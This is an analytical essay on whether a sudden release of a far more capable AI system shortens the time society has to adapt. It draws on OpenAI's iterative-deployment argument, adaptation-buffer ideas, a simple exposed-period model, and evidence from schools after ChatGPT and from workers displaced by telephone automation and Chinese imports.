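# Does the sudden release of a far more capable AI system deny society time to adapt?

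## What a sudden release is and how it could take time away

A sudden release is the public arrival of an AI system whose abilities are well above the trend set by earlier public systems. Many people who build or study AI argue that powerful systems should arrive in smaller steps, and one of their main reasons is that this gives society more time to adapt. Schools have to rewrite exams, employers have to retrain staff, security teams have to repair software and lawmakers have to agree on laws, and it is hard for any of them to start on a problem they have not yet seen. If a weaker system comes first, they can start by adapting to that. The argument applies just as well to a system with good alignment, meaning one that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, because a tool that obeys every instruction can still write a student's essay or a criminal's malware.

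### OpenAI's argument for small steps

The best-known statement of the argument is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from February 2023. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It planned to deploy increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each, arguing that a gradual transition gives citizens and governments time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write rules for it. OpenAI also thought that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so people planning without real systems to study would probably plan for the wrong thing.

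The post added that slowing down might matter for adaptation even if solving alignment did not require it. It also predicted that the final stages of the transition would go fast even if the beginning was slow. These remarks are in slight tension with the main argument, since a series of steps gives people time only if the steps are far enough apart. Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, discussed the related worry that early releases use up time that could have gone to preparation. OpenAI's answer is that people adjust faster when they have concrete systems to look at.

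OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, says the company once pictured AGI as a single moment when toy systems turned into world-changing ones. If that were right, people could learn little from today's systems, and the best they could do would be to practice by treating those systems with more caution than their power deserved. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, a text generator that it at first declined to release in 2019 for fear of misuse. By 2025 it pictured the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore releases each system as it comes, a practice it calls iterative deployment, partly, it says, to give society time to adapt.

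Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to this use of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he pointed out that the company had released GPT-2 gradually, which was already iterative deployment. That seems right. GPT-2 was a staged release, in which a developer first gives a system to a few users, or releases weaker versions, and widens access later. In that case, OpenAI exercised caution by releasing the system in small steps.

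Zvi Mowshowitz gives a more damaging reply in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that progress can be smooth and still exponential, and that people who wait to see the effects of exponential progress before responding will respond too late. The 2025 restatement relies on the observation that models had been growing steadily more useful, but that doesn't guarantee how much time will pass between one model and the next.

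OpenAI's position has since moved some way towards this. The 2023 post had mentioned slowing down mainly for late, critical stages. In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected further capability jumps over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, worried that nobody was prepared for them, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposes that the world should be able to slow frontier development when necessary so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

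### Four things that people call sudden

People use "sudden" to describe at least four different events, which take away different amounts of time to adapt.

A capability jump is the gap between a new system's measured ability and the ability the earlier trend predicted for that date. Whether AI will make large jumps is an old dispute. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines how often technologies jump. It lists ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Although such large jumps are rare, much smaller ones can also leave too little time to adapt.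 A security team with a year of work to do can be in trouble after a jump equal to eight months of progress at the earlier pace, which is too small to appear on a list of historic discontinuities.

Public access to AI can jump even when ability does not. A company may keep a strong model internal for months and then release it to everyone on one day. This immediately closes the internal-public gap, the difference in ability between the company's best internal and public models. ChatGPT was partly an example, because developers could already pay to use closely related OpenAI models before the public had a free chat window.

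Awareness can jump by itself too. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that went only to selected organisations in April 2026, caused alarm well beyond the software industry, yet Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape*, from an association of AI companies, puts its score on one coding benchmark only slightly above an earlier forecast. (Tests aimed at hacking ability gave a more dramatic picture.)

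Fast adoption is a separate matter, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can trail ability by a long way. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense". A system cannot replace many workers until employers put it to work, so slow adoption gives the labour market extra time. It gives much less protection against attacks, which may need only a few quick adopters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, similarly distinguishes the dates when a capability exists, when people deploy it widely and when society begins to change. It recommends that security measures follow the first date, while labour and education policy can follow the last. It also warns decision-makers against assuming that the long gaps seen with past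 technologies will recur with AI.

### What adapting consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. Adaptation in this sense is what the rest of society does about an ability once it has been released. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because it changes the ability, and neither does keeping a model behind a company's own interface, because that changes the spread.

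The framework traces harm through a causal chain in which somebody develops an ability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm results, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can step in before each of the last three links, and Bernardi and colleagues call these interventions avoidance, defence and remedy. In their running example, a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient) and so steal secrets from an arms manufacturer to sell to a hostile state. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and governments can deter others with credible punishment. If the emails arrive, the company can defend itself by training staff, installing tools that flag suspicious messages, and letting very few people open sensitive files, and only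 with a colleague's approval. If the thief gets in, false documents on the servers can spoil the stolen material, and governments can make working for the buyer less attractive to people with the relevant know-how.

Society adapts in a cycle in which people identify the risks, work out possible responses, put the good ones into practice and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep this cycle going its resilience. The cycle can start before any harm occurs. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread. It can also start very late. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international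 coordination. None of these is a lack of warning, which counts against the view that society mostly needs warning.

Staged release does not count as adaptation in this scheme because it changes how the technology spreads, but Bernardi and colleagues still recommend it to give society more time to adapt.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is about how much time restrictions on dangerous models can give. Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, was answering people who think the only protection against AI-assisted terrorism is to keep such models out of circulation for good. She objects that although training the very best model keeps getting more expensive, the price of matching a given level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. Often a task that needs a world-class computing cluster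 can run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can watch the frontier by monitoring a few enormous projects, but to stop anyone from ever having an AI with a given ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, it would have to monitor more people every year, with increasingly intrusive methods and less success.

So a restriction on a fixed ability is temporary. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She says developers can lengthen it by delaying when the ability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting specific dangerous abilities, so that it starts earlier.

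Toner's buffer starts with a clear forecast. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, an essay on cyber defence, start it later, when somebody first demonstrates the ability, and end it when the ability becomes widely available. Warning time is the period before the full ability appeared when weaker public systems showed it was coming. The later start is more convenient here because Toner's would count some months as both warning time and buffer.

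The gap between open-weight and closed models has been measured for hacking ability. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so nobody can withdraw access or enforce safeguards afterwards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months before. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. Society gets this time to adapt only if the developer of the closed model keeps it from the public, or keeps its safeguards intact, until the open models catch up. If the developer sells a new ability to everybody on the first day, without effective safeguards, society gets none of it.

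Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. Progress could bring several new threats within a few years, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse, and she is far less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Ee and Kraprayoon add that a buffer achieves nothing if nobody uses it. They compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years. During that time the country relied on weaker vaccines and too few of its elderly took them, and the policy ended in a devastating wave of deaths.

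### Counting the months

The quantities can go into one sum. None of the authors above uses it. It is a device for comparing cases as unlike as school exams and encryption:

**exposed period = max(0, start delay + work time − warning time − adaptation buffer)**

The start delay is the time between the first clear warning and the start of serious work on a response, and the work time is how long the response takes once it has begun. The formula comes from counting time from the first clear warning. The response is ready after the start delay plus the work time. The ability appears after the warning time and becomes widely available after the warning time plus the buffer. If the response is ready only after the ability is widely available, the exposed period is the time between those two dates, when people live with the ability but without the response. Otherwise, the exposed period is zero.

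In a hypothetical case, a security agency needs 15 months to adapt, including 3 to begin and 12 to do the work. Weaker systems give 10 months of warning, and the developer then limits the full system to a few users for 5 months, so the agency has the 15 months it needs and the exposed period is zero. If the warning were only 2 months and everything else stayed the same, the agency would have 7 months and the exposed period would be 8 months.

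A capability jump is one way in which the warning shrinks like that. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years that progress at the old pace would have needed to produce the same improvement. In computer chess it found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. The same division works for warnings:

**lost warning = size of the jump ÷ yearly trend**

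Suppose that scores on some test rise by 12 points a year, or one point a month, that a system scoring 50 gives the first clear warning, and that the dangerous ability arrives at 60. On the trend, the warning lasts 10 months. A system that reaches 60 by scoring 8 points above the trend would bring the ability 8 months early and leave 2 months of warning. A jump of 10 points or more would leave no warning beforehand, because the system's arrival would be the first sign.

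Any weakness in a test also affects the conversion of its points into months of progress. Scores that cannot exceed 100% flatten near the top, so a given number of points there may represent much more progress than the same number lower down. A system can also jump on one test and stay on the trend on another. But the conversion can be made in practice. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models were 4 months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, behind the closed frontier, which implies a trend of about 24 points a year.

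A steeper trend reduces warning time even without a jump. If scores in the invented case rise smoothly by 24 points a year, the 10 points between first warning and full ability take 5 months, and the exposed period is also 5 months. This illustrates Mowshowitz's objection that many small steps in quick succession can leave people with less time than one surprising step on a slow trend.

A jump in ability does not have to take any time away. If the developer of the surprising system limits it to a few trusted users, and everybody else's models continue along the old trend, the general public gets the ability on the same date as before. The warning is 8 months shorter, the buffer is 8 months longer, and the exposed period stays at zero. A jump takes time away only when it brings forward the date of wide access. The definition of a sudden release therefore depends on public arrival, and a jump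 that stays inside a company is a separate case. The assumption that other models stay on the old trend is fragile, though. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its outputs, and AISI cautions that its measured gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps it saw from two closed models in April 2026.

The table collects these invented cases, in months, with three more that the next paragraphs discuss.

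| Invented case | Start delay | Work time | Warning time | Buffer | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual arrival | 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Jump, released on the usual schedule | 3 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Jump, access restricted until the old date | 3 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| No jump, trend twice as fast | 3 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradual arrival, little concern | 14 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Jump that causes alarm | 1 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
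| Jump, AI does much of the work | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The sum counts exposed months but doesn't measure how much harm each one could do. Eight exposed months are less serious for take-home essays than for engineered viruses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related point that the same released ability can be tolerable in one society and intolerable in another, depending on how resilient each is at the time. The sum also treats a response as finished on a particular date, but real responses arrive in stages and some never work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts at resilience as uneven and largely untested, so for several threats nobody really knows the work time.

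### Lost warning or a faster start

Schools, labour markets, software security and law can each be used to test two rival hypotheses. The first, which underlies OpenAI's argument, is that a sudden jump in AI capability shortens the warning society gets, leaves the other quantities roughly unchanged, and so lengthens the period in which society is exposed. The second is that a jump frightens people into starting to adapt, whereas gradual progress lets them put it off, as governments put off acting on tobacco.

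Both effects can occur together, in which case a jump helps if it shortens the start delay by more months than it removes from the warning. That was impossible in the first invented case, because the start delay was only 3 months and the jump removed 8 months of warning. But suppose people would have ignored the weaker systems and waited 14 months before doing anything serious. Gradual arrival then leaves 11 exposed months, while a jump that removes 8 months of warning but has everyone at work within a month leaves 6. So the disagreement is about how long people wait when nothing startles them, and arguments about whether AI progress is gradual or sudden can't settle that.

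There is some evidence that jumps startle people. AISI reports that the April 2026 jumps, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted international warnings to act, and Ee and Kraprayoon report that the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before any public release of Mythos. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a start delay ends only when serious work begins, and officials who issue warnings are only requesting that work. A hurried response may also have to be redone, so the alarm could shorten the start delay but make the work itself take longer.

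AI complicates both hypotheses because it may shorten the work time. If the new system does enough of the repair to cut 12 months of work to 4, the exposed period in the second invented case falls from 8 months to zero. Pachocki considers the need to build defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. For that to help, defenders need the system before attackers get it, so the buffer matters here too. The system must also be good at the slow parts of the job. Ee and Kraprayoon judge that current AI speeds up finding flaws in software much more than fixing them, since developers have to test each patch for conflicts and administrators have to install it without taking their services down. A hospital or a water utility needs staff who can supervise a new tool before it can use one, and training them can take years.

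## Schools and universities after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, partway through the school year. Almost anybody could use it for free, and it could write a passable essay or answer a homework question in seconds. It passed a million users within days (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*). OpenAI had not tested it in a few schools first, so schools had no time to adapt before students could use it.

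Students took longer to adopt generative AI than that first rush suggests. In the 2024 edition of a survey of undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 66% had used some kind of AI tool, a category that included Grammarly and Google Translate, and just over half had used generative AI for assessed work. By December 2025 the figures were 95% and 94% (Stephenson and Armstrong, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 2026). Uptake was slower still in a county in central China, where Strömberg, Lei and Wu studied 26,811 secondary students for *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026). Few of them used generative AI before 2024, but about 80% did by June 2025.

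### Bans and detectors

New York City, which has the largest school system in the US, blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023. It cited worries about learning, safety and accuracy, though schools could still ask for access. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it, according to Education Week (2023). New York lifted its ban on 18 May. The chancellor, David Banks, explained the change in an op-ed, *ChatGPT Caught NYC Schools Off Guard* (2023). He promised materials for staff and a place to share what worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023).

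The district banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release, so alarm did shorten the district's delay in responding. But the ban never covered the phones and home computers pupils use for homework, and after about four months the district dropped it and began a different response.

Other teachers tried to catch AI writing with detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. OpenAI released one in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it identified only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and OpenAI withdrew it that July. In the 2026 survey, 12% of British undergraduates said they had at some point put AI-written text straight into assessed work. If 12 students out of 100 handed in such text, the detector would catch about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 8 of the other 88, so most of the students it flagged would be innocent.

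Detectors have improved greatly since. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used the commercial detector Pangram, citing a 2025 evaluation that found it made almost no errors in either direction. Even so, it flagged 6.6% of the text by students they had barred from using AI, with two proctors watching each room. They suggest that some students broke the rule, that the detector made some mistakes, and that some people write like a chatbot. A teacher with a flagged essay has to choose among the same explanations, usually without notes from a proctor.

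In the British survey, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One said they avoided certain words in essays in case the words looked like AI.

### Changing the assessments

Australia shows how long a more thorough response takes. Its higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), began with advice. A timeline from TEQSA (2025) lists three letters from its chief commissioner and five webinars in 2022 and 2023. In November 2023 TEQSA published a set of principles, *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), arguing that universities need several kinds of assessment to judge reliably what a student has learned. In March 2024 it warned universities and colleges that it would formally ask them for information, and it did so in June.

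TEQSA's practical guide, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), followed in September 2025 and describes three routes. A university can check what students have learned across the whole degree, within every subject, or mainly across the degree with some checks inside subjects.

The University of New England, in New South Wales, planned to introduce its new assessment system in the first trimester of 2026. UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA*, a post for staff, says that the university's committees had to approve the changes by late December 2025. The system divides assessments into two lanes. For "assured" tasks, the university controls who takes the assessment and what materials they can use. For "learning" tasks, it doesn't control access to materials, and lecturers cannot prohibit AI.

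About 39 months separate the release of ChatGPT from the first redesigned courses. Supervised exams already existed, so most of that time seems to have gone on agreeing what to do and getting it approved. Stephenson and Armstrong think that worries about AI may have pushed some British institutions back to traditional exams at first. Going back to exams is quicker than redesigning courses and curbs cheating, but it also gives up the long essay.

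### How much is finished after four years

American schools started later and have made less progress. In a RAND survey in autumn 2023, described in CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, only 5% of school districts had adopted an AI policy for students, and 31% were writing one. District leaders said they were focusing more on getting teachers to use AI than on setting rules for students (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, 2024). In a RAND survey covering the 2023–24 school year, only 18% of principals said their school or district had given any guidance on AI.

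Low-poverty school districts have been quicker to train teachers in AI. Education Week (2025) reports that nearly 67% of them had introduced training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. If districts kept to their plans, almost all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers by autumn 2025, but only about six in ten high-poverty districts would have.

Students have had less help than teachers. In RAND's 2025 surveys, only 35% of district leaders said they trained students to use AI. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) notes that two states had recently gone beyond advice and required schools to write policies. The share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). These figures suggest that use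 was growing faster than schools could write rules for it.

British universities seem to have adapted further, although the only evidence is what students say. In the December 2025 poll, 65% agreed that their institution had changed assessment a lot because of AI, up from 56% a year before. The share who said their institution provided AI tools had risen from 9% to 38% in two years. But only 48% said teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers.

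### The warning that schools did not use

Language models could write essays before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could produce fluent paragraphs on request. OpenAI had let selected developers use it since June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. This staged release, much like the ones OpenAI now recommends, gave schools about 29 months of warning. Yet New York's schools were, in Banks's phrase, caught off guard.

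The reasons have to be inferred. GPT-3 was mostly visible to programmers, and it was much worse than ChatGPT at following a plain request. A head teacher who looked for its effects in 2021 would probably have found very little. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and found no drop before ChatGPT in the time students spent on the problems that are easiest to hand to a chatbot. (GPT-3 was bad at maths, so records of essay writing might have looked different.)

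Universities were also busy with the pandemic, and their response to it made them more exposed to AI. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that many had replaced exams with 24-hour take-home papers, which raised worries about cheating even before generative AI was common. Some institutions kept these papers after the restrictions ended. So universities had good reasons to rely more on unsupervised writing in the same months that GPT-3 was a warning against it.

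Acting on the warning would also have meant spending money and staff time on a problem that no parent was yet complaining about. In the autumn 2023 survey, only 5% of districts had a student policy, nearly a year after ChatGPT made the news everywhere. Few would probably have written one because of a tool for developers.

### What happened to learning

The best-known evidence that chatbots can harm learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like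 ChatGPT, or with a "tutor" version. The tutor had solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and was instructed to give hints and withhold answers.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% and lowered their exam scores by 17%. An AI tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. The ordinary chatbot's errors don't seem to explain the loss, although it answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. They concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch, and these students did not notice that they had learned less. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show how long the loss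 lasted.

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students in the rooms that allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that result is only marginally significant. Some of the first gain may come from cheating on the test, since it fell to 0.15 standard deviations when the researchers left out students who admitted breaking the rules.

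The two results fit together better once one looks at what the students did with the tool. Most of the Middlebury students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% simply had it do the work. That small group handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but the advantage had gone a week later. Students who mixed the two uses had the highest scores on the first test, even though Pangram flagged 57% of their text. A flagged essay is therefore poor evidence that its author learned nothing. (These groups chose their own way of working, so the comparison between them is not an experiment.)

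The Middlebury trial also fixed how long students could work, whereas at home they can stop once they have an answer. Rismanchian and colleagues, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, the publisher of ALEKS, compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving parts of a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school and 27% in college. It did not fall when a proctor was watching. In proctored tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25%, but that estimate uses only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. By the same method, the odds rose by 85% in tests without a proctor, which is hard to explain except by AI use.

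The largest estimates of harm come from the Chinese county. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen 18%, their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, and their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen 20%. Strömberg and colleagues judge that 81% of the users were outsourcing their homework, because they finished implausibly fast and still scored well. Among users who spent as long on homework as everybody else, exam scores fell little. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because students chose when to start using AI and reported the date from memory, but users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand.

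Reviews that pool experiments are more positive. Fan and colleagues combined 36 studies in higher education, with 7,229 participants, and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found a benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. Fan and colleagues' average includes attitudes such as motivation as well as test scores, and teaching method was the only study feature that reliably changed the result. In most such trials, someone has planned how students will use the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of structured help on more than 6,000 American middle-school students and found only marginal gains a week later. Good lessons with AI are therefore possible, but most students in the Chinese data were not getting them.

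### Would a slower arrival have helped?

The four quantities can be estimated for the University of New England. The start delay ends on the date TEQSA published its principles, and the work time ends on the date the redesigned courses were due to begin. If serious work began earlier in 2023, a few months would move from the start delay to the work time, but the total would stay the same.

| Months, counting the first clear warning as | Start delay | Work time | Warning time | Buffer | Exposed period |
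|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 41 | 27 | 29 | 0 | 39 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 12 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The exposed period is the same in both rows because nobody used the 29 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so those months add as much to the start delay as to the warning time. Many American districts still don't train students. For them, the work has no end date and the exposed period has already passed four years.

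If ChatGPT had arrived a year later and nothing else had changed, schools would probably have treated that year like the previous two. Their response after the release supports this. Study time on ALEKS fell gradually. At the estimated rate of about 3% a quarter, high-school students were spending about 13% less time on word problems after a year, less than half the eventual drop of 31%. Schools had ample warning by then, but few had done much in response.

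The Chinese county is the closest thing to a test of what happens when AI arrives slowly. OpenAI's models were banned in mainland China, and AI use took off only in late 2024 and early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released stronger models. Local schools had about two years to watch what was happening elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of AI use lowered exam marks by around 25% in early 2023 and around 16% by June 2025. The extra time may therefore have removed about a third of the harm, though the remaining loss was still large. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from teachers preparing and how much from students learning to use the tools more sensibly.

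A slower release might have done more if it had given schools a specific task and a deadline. OpenAI could, for instance, have spent a year offering schools a tutor like the Turkish one before opening the general chatbot to everyone. Teachers would have had time to write the solutions and hints that such a tutor needs. But this would have worked only if other companies had held back their chatbots too, since a pupil who wants the answer has no reason to keep using a tutor that won't give it.

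A better argument for slower progress after the release is that some of the defences schools have found depend on what AI can't yet do. Graph problems on ALEKS are safe as long as a student's chatbot can't look at the screen and move the plot itself. If a university spends 39 months redesigning its courses around a weakness like that, the weakness may be gone before the courses begin. The University of New England's assured tasks avoid this problem, because a supervised exam works just as well however good chatbots become.

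## Workers after two fast shocks, automatic telephone exchanges and Chinese imports

A university can redesign its exams and keep the same staff and students, but a worker whose occupation disappears has to find a different one, sometimes in a different town. Economists have measured how long that takes in two American cases. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies replaced most of their local operators with machines, one city at a time. After 2000, a surge of imports from China put intense pressure on towns that made goods such as textiles and furniture.

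### How a city switched to dial telephones

In 1920, telephone operators connected even local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2% of American working women were operators, and their main employer, AT&T, was the largest employer of women in the country. Mechanical switching let callers dial numbers themselves, and in 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending it for large cities.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) treats the switch to automatic exchanges as a natural experiment, in which circumstances, not a researcher, sorted people into an affected group and a comparison group. The switch, called a cutover, took a few minutes, and in cities of up to 100,000 people it usually covered the whole city. Its date varied widely among similar places. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles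 away, kept its operators until March 1939. The outcomes of young women in Lowell in 1930 therefore give some idea of how young women in Lawrence would have fared without the machines.

The comparison would mislead if AT&T had picked cities where women could easily find other work. The company's records suggest that it automated because manual switching became slow and expensive as networks grew, since each new subscriber added to the number of possible connections. A city's population was by far the best predictor of a cutover, and Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for it. They also checked that employment, schooling and marriage had followed similar trends beforehand in cities that switched and cities that did not. Their main sample has 2,845 cities, of which 261 switched by 1940.

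### The operators and the women who came after them

The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched to automatic exchanges. To learn what happened to the women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Many operators took a new surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to identify them in later censuses.

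At the next census, up to ten years after their city switched to automatic exchanges, operators were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not switched. This reduced the share who stayed by about a third. Women over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators who had jobs were in occupations that paid roughly 5% less than those of their counterparts in cities that had not switched. In a 1933 government survey of 78 women who lost their jobs in two cities, 51 had work a year later, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

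Young women who reached working age after the cutover did much better, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, and the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and in restaurant work by 0.8. Teenagers more often went into restaurants, which paid less, and women in their early twenties split more evenly between restaurants and offices. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers, such as doctors who wanted a stenographer for patient notes, had been losing these workers to the telephone company before the cutover.

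The estimated change in employment was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.7 points. The employment figures alone therefore can't rule out that no other jobs replaced them, though the matching growth in offices and restaurants makes that unlikely. Recovery also depended on the wider economy, because young women's employment fell after a cutover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

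### Chinese imports and American towns

Imports from China were already rising in the early 1990s. They grew faster and across more industries after the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes two decades of upheaval in the communities that depended most on manufacturing.

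Economists measure the effects of Chinese imports by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. A zone's exposure depended on what its factories made, so furniture towns faced much more new competition than towns whose products China did not export. American factories might have been failing for other reasons, with imports filling the gap. To account for this, economists look at how fast China's exports of the same goods grew in other rich countries, since American troubles would not explain that growth. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Autor and others used this check and attributed about 80% of the variation in import competition to rising productivity among Chinese exporters.

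The surge in Chinese imports levelled off in 2010, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, looked for recovery over the next nine years. They found that import competition was still lowering employment and income per person in the more exposed zones in 2019. Between 2000 and 2019, it cut the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the observed change. They found little growth in other kinds of work to make up for this, and little change in population, so people mostly neither changed industry nor moved away. Earnings fell most for low-wage workers.

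Cheaper goods benefited shoppers everywhere, but even with generous estimates of that benefit, Autor and colleagues conclude that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of zones. Their method measures how much worse exposed zones did than others, so any effect that reached every zone equally would not show up.

The study that Lehr and Restrepo summarise also followed individual workers through their social security records. From 1992 to 2007, the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's pay relative to workers whose industries faced no Chinese competition.

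### Why adjustment can wait for a new generation

*Summary of "Technological transitions with skill heterogeneity across generations"* (Peters, 2020) outlines a theory by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar of why some technological transitions are so slow and unequal. In their model, the pace depends on how specific people's skills are to a technology and how much it costs to acquire new ones. If a bookkeeper's skills are nearly useless in the growing occupations, higher wages there will attract few bookkeepers. The workforce then changes mainly because young people choose different training and older people retire. Each young person weighs the cost of training against the extra pay over a whole career, so training is a much better investment at 18 than at 55.

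Employers cannot change how fast new generations enter the workforce. Lehr and Restrepo assume that a new generation replaces about 2% of workers a year. At that rate alone, replacing half of them takes 35 years. They estimate that a further 1.8% of workers a year left the jobs that Chinese imports disrupted, and 2.7% a year left routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, that machines took over. For the import case, the combined rate is 3.8% a year, so half the affected workers would have left those jobs or been replaced by a new generation after about 18 years. This is consistent with the damage that Autor and colleagues still found in 2019.

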